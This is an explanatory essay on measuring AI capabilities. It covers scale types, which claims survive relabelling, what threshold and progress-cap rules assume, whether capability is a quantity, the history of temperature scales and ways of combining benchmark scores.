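# Measuring AI capabilities: numerical scales, rankings and threshold standards

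## What kinds of scale are there, and which rules need which?

Measuring AI capabilities means finding out what artificial intelligence systems can do and recording the results in a form that allows comparison. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems scored by the percentage solved. Many existing and proposed rules for advanced AI depend on how capable a system is. A regulator that wants to require outside testing, or to block a release, once a system becomes "too capable" must define that term. The rule could specify a threshold score, an existing system that new ones may not surpass, or a maximum improvement per year. These options rest on quite different assumptions about what the numbers represent.

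A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its performance is what it did on one occasion. The two can easily differ. For example, a model that knows enough chemistry to pass an exam may fail because the testing software cut its answers short. Risk is the chance and severity of harm, which depend on who has access to the system and what safeguards surround it, as well as on what it can do. A regulator usually cares about risk, writes the rule about capability, and observes only performance. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the gap between capability and performance using a distinction from metrology, the science of measurement. A raw benchmark score is an instrument's indication, like the height of mercury in a tube. Capability is the measurement outcome, which evaluators have to infer from indications using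 a statistical model.

### Four kinds of scale

The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. When it issued its final report in 1940, its 19 members were as divided as at the start. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had served as the committee's test case, thought the real disagreement was over the word "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined it broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve everything the scale represents. Measurement theorists call such a change an admissible transformation.

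The numbers on a nominal scale are only names, like those on football shirts, and can be changed freely as long as no two players share a number. The numbers on an ordinal scale represent order. For example, the Mohs scale of hardness ranks minerals by which scratch which, from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. Squaring these numbers would lose no information, because the mineral with the higher number would still scratch the one with the lower.

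An interval scale also represents the relative sizes of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the usual examples. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which keeps equal temperature differences equal. The zero point is a convention, so ratios between values are not meaningful. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, so the ratio is no longer two to one.

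On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit is arbitrary. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Temperature can be measured on a ratio scale too, in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. On that scale, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is about a tenth hotter than one at 30.

Perrier applies the scheme to AI.

| Scale | Admissible relabelling | Familiar example | AI example from Perrier |
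|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap | Football shirt numbers | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mineral hardness | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Celsius temperature | A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

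The ratio-scale examples all measure a system's size or the resources it uses, not what it can do. Perrier calls the one interval scale for capability "hypothetical."

### Which claims stay true under relabelling

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turned Stevens's idea into a criterion for statements. A statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of those quantities. Suppes starts with the sentence "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶", which a physicist could not call true or false without knowing the unit. The claim that the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth, however, is true in both grams and tons. A sentence that fails the criterion is "meaningless" only in a technical sense. It may be intelligible, but its truth depends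 on an arbitrary choice, such as the unit.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are released in that order and score 20, 50 and 60 on a benchmark of 100 questions. A rule's threshold is the level of an older reference model, which scores 40. Suppose also that the scores represent only order.

Suppose the benchmark's makers replace the test. The old one had 20 easy questions that all the models solve, 30 medium ones that B and C solve, 10 hard ones that only C solves, and 40 that no model solves. The new one has 10 easy, 10 medium and 70 hard questions, plus 10 that no model solves. The models and their order haven't changed, but the scores are now 10, 20 and 90. The reference model, which solves the easy questions and some of the medium ones, drops from 40 to 15. The table also shows two milder relabellings, of the kinds that interval and ratio scales allow.

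| | Old test | New test (same order) | Old score × 2, plus 100 | Old score × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 140 | 200 |
| Reference model | 40 | 15 | 180 | 400 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| Model C | 60 | 90 | 220 | 600 |
| Gain from A to B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Gain from B to C | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| C divided by A | 3 | 9 | 1.57 | 3 |

"B is above the line" is true in every column. "The second gain was smaller than the first" is true on the old test and false on the new one, so it is meaningless on an ordinal scale. It is meaningful on an interval scale, where the new test's labels are not admissible and every admissible relabelling keeps the second gain at exactly a third of the first. "C is three times as capable as A" stays true only in the last column. Comparisons of averages have the same problem as comparisons of differences. On the old test, B scores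 50 and the average of A and C is 40, but on the new one B scores 20 and the average is 50.

The claim about the line stays true only because the line moved with the models. If the rule had set the limit at 40 points, B would have been over it on the old test and well under it on the new one, which is the same problem as with the sun's mass. The solution is to state what the number depends on. Dzhafarov argues in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that any unambiguous statement that fails the criterion can be rewritten as an equivalent one that passes, by making explicit every constant that varies with the choice of measurement. For a threshold, this means tying the number to one version of one test, or to a reference system that evaluators can test again.

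Another of Suppes's examples concerns intelligence testing but also bears on AI. A 7-year-old scores 3 and a 12-year-old scores 7 on a test whose scores carry only order. Divided by age, the younger person's score is lower (0.43 against 0.58). Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the order of the test scores, but now the younger person's score divided by age is higher (0.86 against 0.58). "Capability per dollar" and "capability per unit of computing power" have the same form, since the denominator is a proper quantity but the numerator may carry only order.

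### What each kind of rule assumes

A threshold standard, which takes effect when a system reaches a stated point, needs only a scale that ranks systems by capability. So does the simplest comparative standard, a ban on systems more capable than a named reference model. In both cases the regulator only has to determine which side of a point a system falls on, and changing the scale's numbers doesn't affect the answer as long as the order stays the same. This is an advantage because regulators can enforce the rule even if nobody knows how much more capable one model is than another.

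Ranking systems in order still depends on two assumptions. For any two systems, one must be at least as capable as the other, and the relation must be transitive, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Perrier notes that AI systems may break these conditions, since one system can excel at some tasks while lagging on others. If a new model is better than the reference model at programming but worse at biology, there may be no overall ranking between them, and a regulator then can't determine whether the new model is "more capable than the reference model". A regulator can avoid this by limiting the rule to a single set of tasks, but the rule then doesn't cover capabilities on other tasks.

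A rule can also simply declare that capability is the score on a named test. Philosophers call this operationalism: the measuring procedure defines the attribute. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, illustrates it with rocks. Researchers rank ten rocks by which scratches which, number them 1 to 10, and give each new rock the number of the softest one in the set that is harder than it. The numbers represent only order, but with the ten rocks fixed, other researchers can replicate the results and even use average hardness for prediction. Hand quotes the measurement theorist Niederée, who found this approach suitable for "bureaucrats" in search of plausible formal decision rules but thought that in many other settings it begs the question. Hand views it more favorably, because shared conventions make discussion possible and measures that predict well are useful. But Hand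 also warns that using a proxy, something measured in place of what people care about, as a control mechanism can distort the objective, and gives educational league tables and the audits of British university research as examples. A legal limit on a test score is also a control mechanism, and a developer can meet it by lowering the score without lowering the capability.

A proposal to pace AI development by capping the jump between models, or progress per year, needs an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. If a scale only ranks models, any numbers that preserve the ranking are equally valid, so a developer could choose numbers that make its latest jump tiny and the regulator could choose others that make it enormous. Indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted to many benchmarks, are attempts to provide comparable differences.

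Some claims that sound like ratios need only an interval scale. For example, "Progress was twice as fast this year as last" compares two differences over equal periods, so it stays true if the zero point or the unit changes.

A rule that caps the rate of AI progress can be ambiguous even when progress is measured on an interval scale. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, cite N. H. Anderson's observation that the same process can be measured by its duration or its velocity, that both are valid interval scales, and that statistics computed on them may differ a good deal. If successive models finish a job in 8, 4 and 2 hours, the improvements in hours are 4 and then 2, so progress is slowing. Measured in jobs per day, the same models manage 3, 6 and 12, so the improvements are 3 and then 6, and progress is speeding up. Whoever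 writes the rule has to specify which measure it uses, because measurement theory doesn't settle the choice.

A rule such as "No system may be more than twice as capable as today's best" needs a scale with a true zero, so someone must define what zero capability would be. Stevens thought that psychologists could mostly do without a true zero, and that they could test intelligence usefully without defining zero intelligence. A benchmark has a zero, but a system that scores zero has only failed those particular questions and might have solved easier ones. Percentages also have a ceiling, so a model at 60 per cent cannot double its score, however much it improves. Velleman and Wilkinson say that because of this ceiling, percentages fit none of Stevens's four types.

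The energy and computing time that go into training have ratio scales, but a model trained with ten times the energy is not necessarily ten times as capable. Hand discusses a parallel case from the psychology of hunger. The amount of food an animal eats lies on a ratio scale as an amount of food, but as a measure of hunger it is at best ordinal, because the logarithm of the amount would have served just as well.

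Adding capability scores across domains requires a common unit, which separate scales don't provide even if each is good. Suppose model P scores 70 in programming and 30 in biology, while Q scores 40 and 50. P leads by 100 to 90. But if the biology scale has its own arbitrary unit, its scores can all be doubled without changing what they mean, and then Q leads by 140 to 130. This happens even if both are ratio scales, just as the sum of a length and a weight depends on whether the weight is in grams or kilograms. A regulator who limits total capability therefore has to judge how much capability in biology matters relative to capability in programming, which no test can determine.

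### Should scale types restrict statistics at all?

Stevens also drew a conclusion that many statisticians rejected. In ordinal data, only the order of values is meaningful, so strictly one should use only statistics that depend on order, such as the median, and not the mean. Stevens immediately softened this rule. Psychologists routinely averaged data even though most of their scales were ordinal, and he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. The dispute matters for AI because evaluators routinely average benchmark scores.

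The most famous attack is a two-page parable, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor who teaches that nobody may average test scores, but secretly averages them himself, retires and sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician calculates the mean (54.3) and standard deviation (16.0) of all the numbers that went into the machine and compares them with the freshmen's mean of 50.3. The gap is ten times what chance would typically produce, and its probability is below one in a hundred for any distribution, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor objects that these are not even ordinal numbers, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

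Velleman and Wilkinson make the point more carefully, using a raffle. Guests at a reception receive tickets numbered from 1 as they arrive, and number 126 wins. One guest checks whether 126 is her number, which treats it as a name. She then remarks that there seem to be fewer than 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count with a true zero. Both readings are correct, so scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, and is not a fixed attribute of the data. They also repeat the statistician John Tukey's argument that an instrument with small calibration errors does not give a perfect interval scale, but treating its readings only as ranks would discard most of the information in them.

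Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give what seems to be the right answer to the parable. The shirt numbers are nominal when they are used to name players, but the statistician's conclusion was about the machine's bias towards low numbers. Differences in that bias are comparable. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove this by imagining the output of two machines mixed in equal parts, so that the mixture's bias is the average of the two. Lord's test is therefore consistent with Stevens's principle. They advise asking whether the inference is valid rather than whether the test is admissible. In 1965 Adams, Fagot and Robinson, in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, had already proposed judging a statistic relative to the statements people make about it, and Hand takes the same view. Velleman and Wilkinson come close to this view.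 They want analysts to explore data freely, but agree that analysts who reach a conclusion should then check whether it requires a scale that those data can reasonably be expected to have.

So there is no need to forbid regulators to compute averages. An average benchmark score is the share of the tasks that a model solves, and a rule that says "no more than 70 per cent of these tasks" is valid, much as Lord's mean could be used to answer a question about the machine. The problem arises when regulators treat the same figure as an amount of capability and reason about gaps or multiples. The case for leniency is also weaker in law than in research. An analyst looking for patterns can make a doubtful assumption and correct it later, but a company whose product is at stake has a strong incentive to look for the labelling that suits it.

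Some comparisons of means are safe even on an ordinal scale. Hand notes that for particular data the order of two means may hold under every order-preserving relabelling. This happens when one group stochastically dominates the other, meaning that for any level, the share of its results above that level is at least as large as the other group's. A regulator with only ordinal scores could check for dominance before relying on a comparison of means.

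### Declaring the scale in advance

Perrier describes AI evaluation as a field of largely incomparable results and proposes making people state these assumptions. Every measurement claim would come with four declarations: the things being measured and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the set of transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. For a cap on yearly progress, the declarations might cover which models count and which tasks they compete on, the use of real numbers, the statistical model that turns answers into scores, and the claim that only linear relabellings are admissible. The last claim would be the most open to dispute, since whoever makes it has to show why the new test in the example above, with its 70 hard questions, is not just as good as the old one. Perrier suggests that validated measures of this kind could support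 licensing thresholds similar to the safety standards of other industries. They would also let regulators use quantitative risk analysis, which requires variables of known scale type.

So far this is a research programme, and Perrier presents it as one. It rests on the hypothesis that AI systems have stable underlying attributes. Consistent and predictive measurements would be evidence for this. Stability is a strong assumption because developers keep adjusting models after training, so an attribute may change while evaluators are still measuring it. A measure that is valid in one domain may also be invalid in another.

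## What makes a property quantitative rather than qualitative?

An attribute can be stable without having an amount. A person's blood group, for example, stays the same for life, but nobody has more blood group than anyone else. So even if AI systems have stable capabilities, those capabilities may not have amounts for a score to represent. Philosophers have debated since antiquity what separates attributes with amounts from those without, mostly using heat, colour and sensation as examples.

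### Qualities that come in degrees

In the *Categories*, Aristotle distinguished quantities, such as lines, bodies and times, from qualities, such as justice, health, hotness and paleness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that quantities can be equal or unequal but have no degrees, since one thing is not "more four-foot" than another. He thought that qualities do have degrees, since one thing can be paler than another, but cannot be equal or unequal. He also counted natural capacities, such as those of boxers and runners, as qualities, so on this view one runner can be more capable than another even though capability is not a quantity.

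Aristotle left it unclear whether two degrees of paleness are two different qualities or one quality at two intensities. Duns Scotus, a medieval philosopher, argued that a quality grows more intense by the addition of smaller degrees. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme drew intensities as figures, with a horizontal line for time and the height above it for the intensity at each moment. A body that speeds up steadily from rest produces a triangle, which has the same area as a rectangle on the same base and half as tall. The area represents distance, so the body travels as far as one that moves throughout at half the final speed. People can check this result because they can measure distance independently. Oresme drew similar figures for heat and whiteness, but nobody could check whether twice the height in those figures corresponded to anything.

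Kant later separated extensive magnitudes from intensive ones. In his account, people represent an extensive magnitude, such as length, by putting its parts together. They take in an intensive magnitude, such as warmth, all at once, and can represent its degrees only by imagining it fade to nothing. Nineteenth-century scientists made this distinction less clear by linking temperature and hue to velocities and wavelengths, and by finding ways to add electrical resistances, which have no spatial parts in Kant's sense.

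The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described how physics assigns numbers to qualities in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). For Duhem, a larger quantity consists of smaller ones added together. Qualities don't add up this way. No number of snowballs would heat an oven, an example he took from Diderot, and no number of mediocre geometers would equal an Archimedes. But physicists can still number a quality if they find a quantity that rises and falls with it, as the volume of mercury does with warmth. The number then labels an intensity, and a body at 20 degrees does not contain two lots of 10 degrees. Similarly, a benchmark score might order models reliably even though a capability of 60 isn't made up of two capabilities of 30.

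### Three kinds of concept

In the twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel applied the distinction to concepts instead of attributes. A classificatory concept sorts things into classes, such as hot and cold. A comparative concept, such as "warmer than", orders things, which requires a way to tell when two things rank equally and when one exceeds the other. A quantitative concept gives each thing a number. Rules for AI use all three kinds. "Able to find security flaws unaided" is classificatory, "more capable than last year's best model" is comparative, and "above 150 on the index" is quantitative.

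In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), Carnap claimed that the difference between qualitative and quantitative lies in our language, not in nature. He listed five rules that people have to settle before they have a temperature scale. Two define when bodies are equally warm and when one is warmer than another. Two more assign numbers to recognisable states, such as melting ice and boiling water. The last defines when two differences in temperature are equal.

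The designers of a capability index could easily supply most of these rules. They could choose a set of tests to decide which of two models is ahead, and set the scores of two well-known models at 0 and 100. The rule about equal differences is much harder to supply, because deciding when the gap between two weak models is the same size as the gap between two strong ones requires assumptions beyond the test results.

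### What a quantity needs

In 1901, the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions that would justify such a rule. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, restate them for objects that people can both compare and combine, such as rods laid end to end.

The rods must first have a transitive order that covers every pair. Combining them must then behave like addition. Two rods joined together are longer than either alone, joining longer rods gives a longer result, and the way three rods are grouped when joined doesn't affect the total length. If one rod is longer than another, there must also be a third rod short enough to fit in the gap. Finally, the Archimedean condition rules out infinite differences by requiring that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, extend past any long one.

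If all these conditions hold, we can give every rod a positive number so that joining rods corresponds to adding their numbers. The result is a ratio scale. Most of the conditions must be true of any quantity that adds, but the one about the gap concerns which rods are available rather than what length is like.

The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the British committee on sensation, thought that measuring a property without relying on other measurements always required a physical way of combining things. He accepted that scientists could measure density or temperature indirectly, through laws connecting them to other quantities. But nobody can physically add one sensation of loudness to another, and Campbell did not think psychologists had found any regularities universal enough to count as laws.

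Capability does poorly by this standard. The obvious way to combine two AI systems is to have them work on a task together. But two copies of a model that make the same mistakes will solve only what one copy would have solved, so the pair is no more capable than either copy alone. A strong model paired with a weak one might do worse than it would alone, if it accepts the weak one's errors. More generally, Perrier argues that length has well-established axioms, while the basis for combining AI attributes can be tenuous.

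### Quantity without addition

Campbell's requirement turned out to be too strict. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which can reveal additive structure even when nobody can combine the objects. It requires an outcome that depends on two factors and uses only the order of the outcomes. One of Narens and Luce's examples is an animal that prefers some combinations of food and delay to others. If a longer wait exactly cancels out a larger meal, the increase in delay and the increase in food matter equally to the animal, so steps in one factor can be used to measure steps in the other.

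Suppose three models attempt tasks at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solves at each level, but only the order of the nine numbers matters.

| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 45 | 75 |
| Model C | 40 | 65 | 90 |

The models are in the same order in every column, and the difficulty levels are in the same order in every row. Measurement theorists call this independence, or single cancellation, and it is necessary but far from sufficient for an additive scale.

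The more demanding test is double cancellation. Model A does better on medium tasks than B does on hard ones (30 against 20). If capability and ease add up, the step from hard to medium tasks must be larger than the step from A to B. B also does better on easy tasks than C does on medium ones (75 against 65), so the step from medium to easy must be larger than the step from B to C. Together, these imply that the step from hard to easy is larger than the step from A to C, so A should do better on easy tasks than C does on hard ones. It does, by 60 to 40, so the table passes. For example, adding capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 for models A, B and C to ease values of 0, 1.5 and 3 for hard, medium and easy tasks reproduces the order of all nine cells.

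If we swap the 60 and the 40, A solves 40 per cent of the easy tasks and C solves 60 per cent of the hard ones. Every row and column keeps its order, so the rankings alone don't reveal a problem. But the table now fails double cancellation, and no numbers for capability and ease can reproduce it. Rescaling the percentages doesn't help, because the argument used only which of two numbers was larger. The failure may be because C has a skill that matters mainly for hard tasks, which a single level of capability doesn't capture.

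A small table that passes doesn't prove much, because very different numbers can fit it. The original table also fits capabilities of 0, 1 and 5.5 with ease levels of 0, 5 and 10. The improvement from B to C is then 4.5 times the improvement from A to B, whereas the earlier numbers made the two equal. To narrow the range of numbers that fit, evaluators need many more models and finer levels of difficulty. The full theorem also requires an Archimedean condition and enough levels of each factor to balance one step against another. If all the conditions hold, the result is an interval scale, which a cap on yearly progress requires.

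### Do people discover quantities or create them?

Luce and Suppes belonged to the representational school, which defines measurement as mapping relations among objects onto relations among numbers. On this definition, calling capability a quantity means that relations such as "at least as capable as" satisfy the right axioms. This makes the claim precise, but real comparisons rarely fit the axioms exactly. Even with rods, "looks the same length as" isn't transitive, because differences too small to see can add up to a visible one. Critics also complain that the theory explains little about how people build or correct instruments. Rizza (2025) replies that several recent critics have misjudged the theory by detaching it from the scientific work that motivated it.

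Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, thinks that measurement theorists of this kind misunderstand how numbers relate to the world. Michell (2020) defends an older tradition, running from Euclid to Hölder, in which a quantity is an attribute with enough internal structure to be measured. Its magnitudes stand in ratios to one another whether or not anyone measures them, and measuring means estimating those ratios. Whether an attribute has this structure is therefore a factual question, and some attributes may lack it.

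Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, gives a science that aims to measure an attribute two tasks. The scientific task is to show that the attribute is quantitative, and the instrumental task is to build procedures for estimating its magnitudes. He argues that psychologists mostly went straight to the instrumental task. They could do so because Stevens's broad definition counts almost any test score as a measurement. Michell (2000) called the study of psychological testing a "pathology of science" because the field had disguised its failure to test its central hypothesis. The same criticism applies to anyone who publishes a capability index and treats its numbers as evidence that the capability is quantitative.

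The psychologists Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered that researchers do test the hypothesis, though indirectly. Item response theory, which the next section describes, predicts the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, subtracts difficulty from ability, much as the table above adds capability and ease. Researchers assume that ability is a quantity and check whether the answers fit the model. A good fit supports that assumption together with the model's other assumptions.

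*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a reply to Michell, argues that any procedure would fail the cancellation tests given enough data, because no behaviour depends on a single trait and nothing else. This seems right, so nobody should expect AI results to pass exactly. The quantity hypothesis still needs testing, but the question becomes how large the departures are and whether they would change a decision. A regulator can tolerate a few violations among models that are far from the limit, but not violations that determine which side of it a model falls on.

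Operationalists avoid the issue by letting the measuring procedure define the attribute. The physicist Percy Bridgman went as far as to hold that length measured with rulers and length measured with light pulses were strictly two different concepts. By the same reasoning, two programming benchmarks would define two programming capabilities, and it would make no sense to say that either one overstates how well a model can program. Realists object that scientists talk about measurement errors and try to reduce them, which presupposes something for the measurements to be wrong about. Evaluators make the same assumption when they discount a model's score because it had seen the test questions in advance.

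The philosopher Jo Wolff agrees with the realists that quantities exist independently of our procedures, but her 2020 account gives no special role to addition. It relies instead on translations, which move every value of an attribute to another value while preserving all the relations among them. If every mass doubled, for example, whatever balanced before would still balance. For an attribute to be quantitative, its translations must form what mathematicians call an Archimedean ordered group. This means that one can carry out translations in succession, undo them and rank them by size, and that enough repetitions of a small one will exceed any larger one.

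Masses meet this condition, and so do dates, which can't be added together but can all shift by a year. An attribute that has only an order does not meet it, because one shift might move the low values a long way and the high values slightly, another might do the opposite, and there would be no fact about which shift was larger. For capability to meet the condition, it must be possible to compare the size of a step up from a weak model with the size of a step up from a strong one.

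Hasok Chang and Eran Tal are more interested in how scientists come to be justified in using a scale. Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) surveys a turn in the field towards the history of instruments and the models scientists use to interpret them. On this approach, scientists derive a measured value from a model of the whole measurement process, including the object, the instrument and the surroundings. They can trust the value when it fits their background theory and when different instruments and models agree. This is a form of coherentism, because no single measurement or definition serves as the foundation for the rest.

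### How warmth became temperature

Temperature, the main case in Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the best-known example of an ordering that became a numerical scale. Most of the difficulty was in meeting Carnap's rule about equal differences, which requires a way to tell when two differences in temperature are equal.

People first judged temperature by touch, which orders things from cold to hot, but not reliably. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. People then developed the thermoscope, an unnumbered tube in which a fluid visibly expands or contracts. They accepted thermoscopes because the results mostly matched touch, and then used them to correct touch where the two conflicted.

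A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included the melting of butter and the heat of the human body. A thermoscope is good enough to test them, since it only has to return to the same mark each time. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary with the air pressure and even the vessel. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water instead.

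With two fixed points, instrument makers could divide the space between them into 100 equal parts. But thermometers containing different fluids agreed at 0 and 100 and disagreed in between. According to figures that Chang reproduces, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, one would already have to know the temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach later concluded that there was no fact about which fluid was right, and that scientists had to choose one as the standard.

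Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century Genevan, tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature should be exactly halfway between the two, and mercury thermometers gave the closest reading to that. But he assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. His critics held theories of heat that contradicted this assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

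In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, so mercury failed this test. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. The test used very little theory and eliminated instruments that couldn't all be right, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

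The theory came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. From 1848 he worked on defining temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, without reference to any particular substance. His final definition gave temperature a true zero. Nobody could build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour and used the results to correct gas thermometers. The corrections were small, which explained why Regnault's air thermometers had worked so well.

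Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists use the standard they inherited to build a better one, which they then use to correct the original. The reasoning is circular, but the agreement among instruments and theory kept improving, which an arbitrary choice of fluid would not explain. Carnap's rule about equal differences began as a convention and was eventually supported by strong evidence.

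A crude order and a few disputed instruments can apparently lead to a real quantity, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure capability. But benchmarks may lack an advantage of early thermometers, which ranked objects in the same order of warmth whether they used mercury, alcohol or air, even though the sizes of their steps differed. (Water is an exception near freezing, where it contracts as it warms.) Without that shared order, there would have been little to refine. A model can also be trained on questions similar to those in a test, whereas an object can't be trained to produce a particular temperature reading.

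### Does capability have an amount?

The answer depends partly on what a capability is. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model is able to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add if adding best explains its output, whether or not it has intentions. Evaluators can check this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right, but it fails the first check.

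To test for a capability, evaluators discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task and see how often the rest succeed. They repeat this under various background conditions, such as different prompts. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one of them, it has the capability.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would succeed when it tried. This makes a capability a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. A vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, and a model behind a filter that blocks its harmful outputs can still produce them. Training a model to refuse requests mostly changes how often it tries, not whether it would succeed. Harding and Sharadin admit that a hypothetical model whose refusals nobody could ever overcome is a problem for their account. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that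 it had lost the ability.

In Carnap's terms, the definition is classificatory, because a model either can or can't do a particular thing, given a test and a required level of reliability. Models can still differ by degree. One may succeed more often than another, on a wider range of tasks, or with less effort from the people drawing the capability out. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the computing power needed to bring out a capability by further training as a proxy for this effort. The definition doesn't combine these differences into a single amount, and a model could easily be ahead on one and behind on another.

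Even comparing success rates involves a choice of test conditions. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, provided it is still attempting the task. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, model capability as what remains after averaging over the natural ways of phrasing a question. Suppose model D solves 90 per cent of a set of tasks with the best prompt and 40 per cent on average, while model E solves 70 and 65 per cent. D is more capable by the first definition and E by the second. A regulator worried about a determined attacker should probably use the first, and a hospital that wants consistent answers to its staff's everyday questions should use the second.

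Once that choice is made, the conjoint tests can help distinguish three hypotheses. If capability is a quantity, large tables of models and tasks should approximately satisfy double cancellation. If it can only be ordered, models should keep the same ranking at every level of difficulty, but double cancellation should fail. If it is a bundle of different abilities, even the rankings should change from one kind of task to another.

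The case for treating capability as an amount is that a single level might explain success across many tasks, just as temperature explains the readings of many thermometers. Such a level would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of one test. However, the hypothesis requires each task to have the same difficulty for every model, which is doubtful if tasks that are easy for one model are hard for another. Jo and Wilson add that theories of human testing treat mistakes as random noise, but AI models make systematic mistakes in response to superficial changes such as rewording or formatting. Thermodynamics also gave equal differences in temperature a place in well-tested laws, and no theory yet does this for capability. Capability is therefore most plausibly an amount within a narrow family of tasks that differ mainly in difficulty, and even there evaluators have to test whether it is one.

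Those who think that capability has only an order can point out that the steps in it seem to differ in kind. Learning to carry digits and learning to construct a proof are both progress in mathematics, but it isn't clear what it would mean for one to be twice as large as the other. Evaluators can rank models without settling that question. But any test with a score produces a ranking, so before treating one as an order of capability, evaluators should check that other tests of the same ability rank the models in the same way, as the thermoscopes did for warmth.

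The bundle hypothesis fits best with the way people describe capabilities. Harding and Sharadin analyse claims that a model is able to do some particular thing, and "capable" on its own leaves that thing unstated. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing that treat a test-taker's capability as a list of skills they have or lack. Each question requires certain skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Someone who can only add and someone who can only subtract have different capabilities, but neither is more capable than the other.

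The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt make a similar point about what they call Ballung concepts, such as poverty or the quality of PhD programmes. These concepts have so many aspects that a single number loses part of their meaning, so measuring them requires either a table of indicators or different measures for different purposes. General capability looks like a concept of this kind, so anyone who claims to have captured it in one number should bear the burden of proof.

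Ranking systems by a bundle of skills can still make sense if the skills build on one another. Jo and Wilson also describe models in which some skills depend on others. If every system learned the same skills in the same sequence, each system's list of skills would contain the lists of all the weaker ones, and ranking them would lose no information. How closely AI skills follow such a sequence has to be tested, and the answer can change. Developers can train a model intensively on one skill while neglecting the ones that used to come before it, so a scale that suited one generation of models may not suit the next.

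## How are many test results turned into one capability score?

Even if general capability is a bundle of skills, evaluators publish single numbers for it, and a regulator who wants a limit or a yearly cap will probably use one of them. Turning results on many tests into one number is called scalarisation. Evaluators can average the scores, fit a statistical model in which a hidden level of capability explains them, or express the results in a unit from outside the tests, such as the time people need for the same work.

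### Averaging the scores

Averaging assumes that each observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε, which averages to zero and is unrelated to θ. Psychologists call this model classical test theory and write it φ = θ + ε. Jo and Wilson point out that averaging also assumes that all questions are equally informative about capability. Nearly every published benchmark figure depends on that assumption, but evaluators seldom state it.

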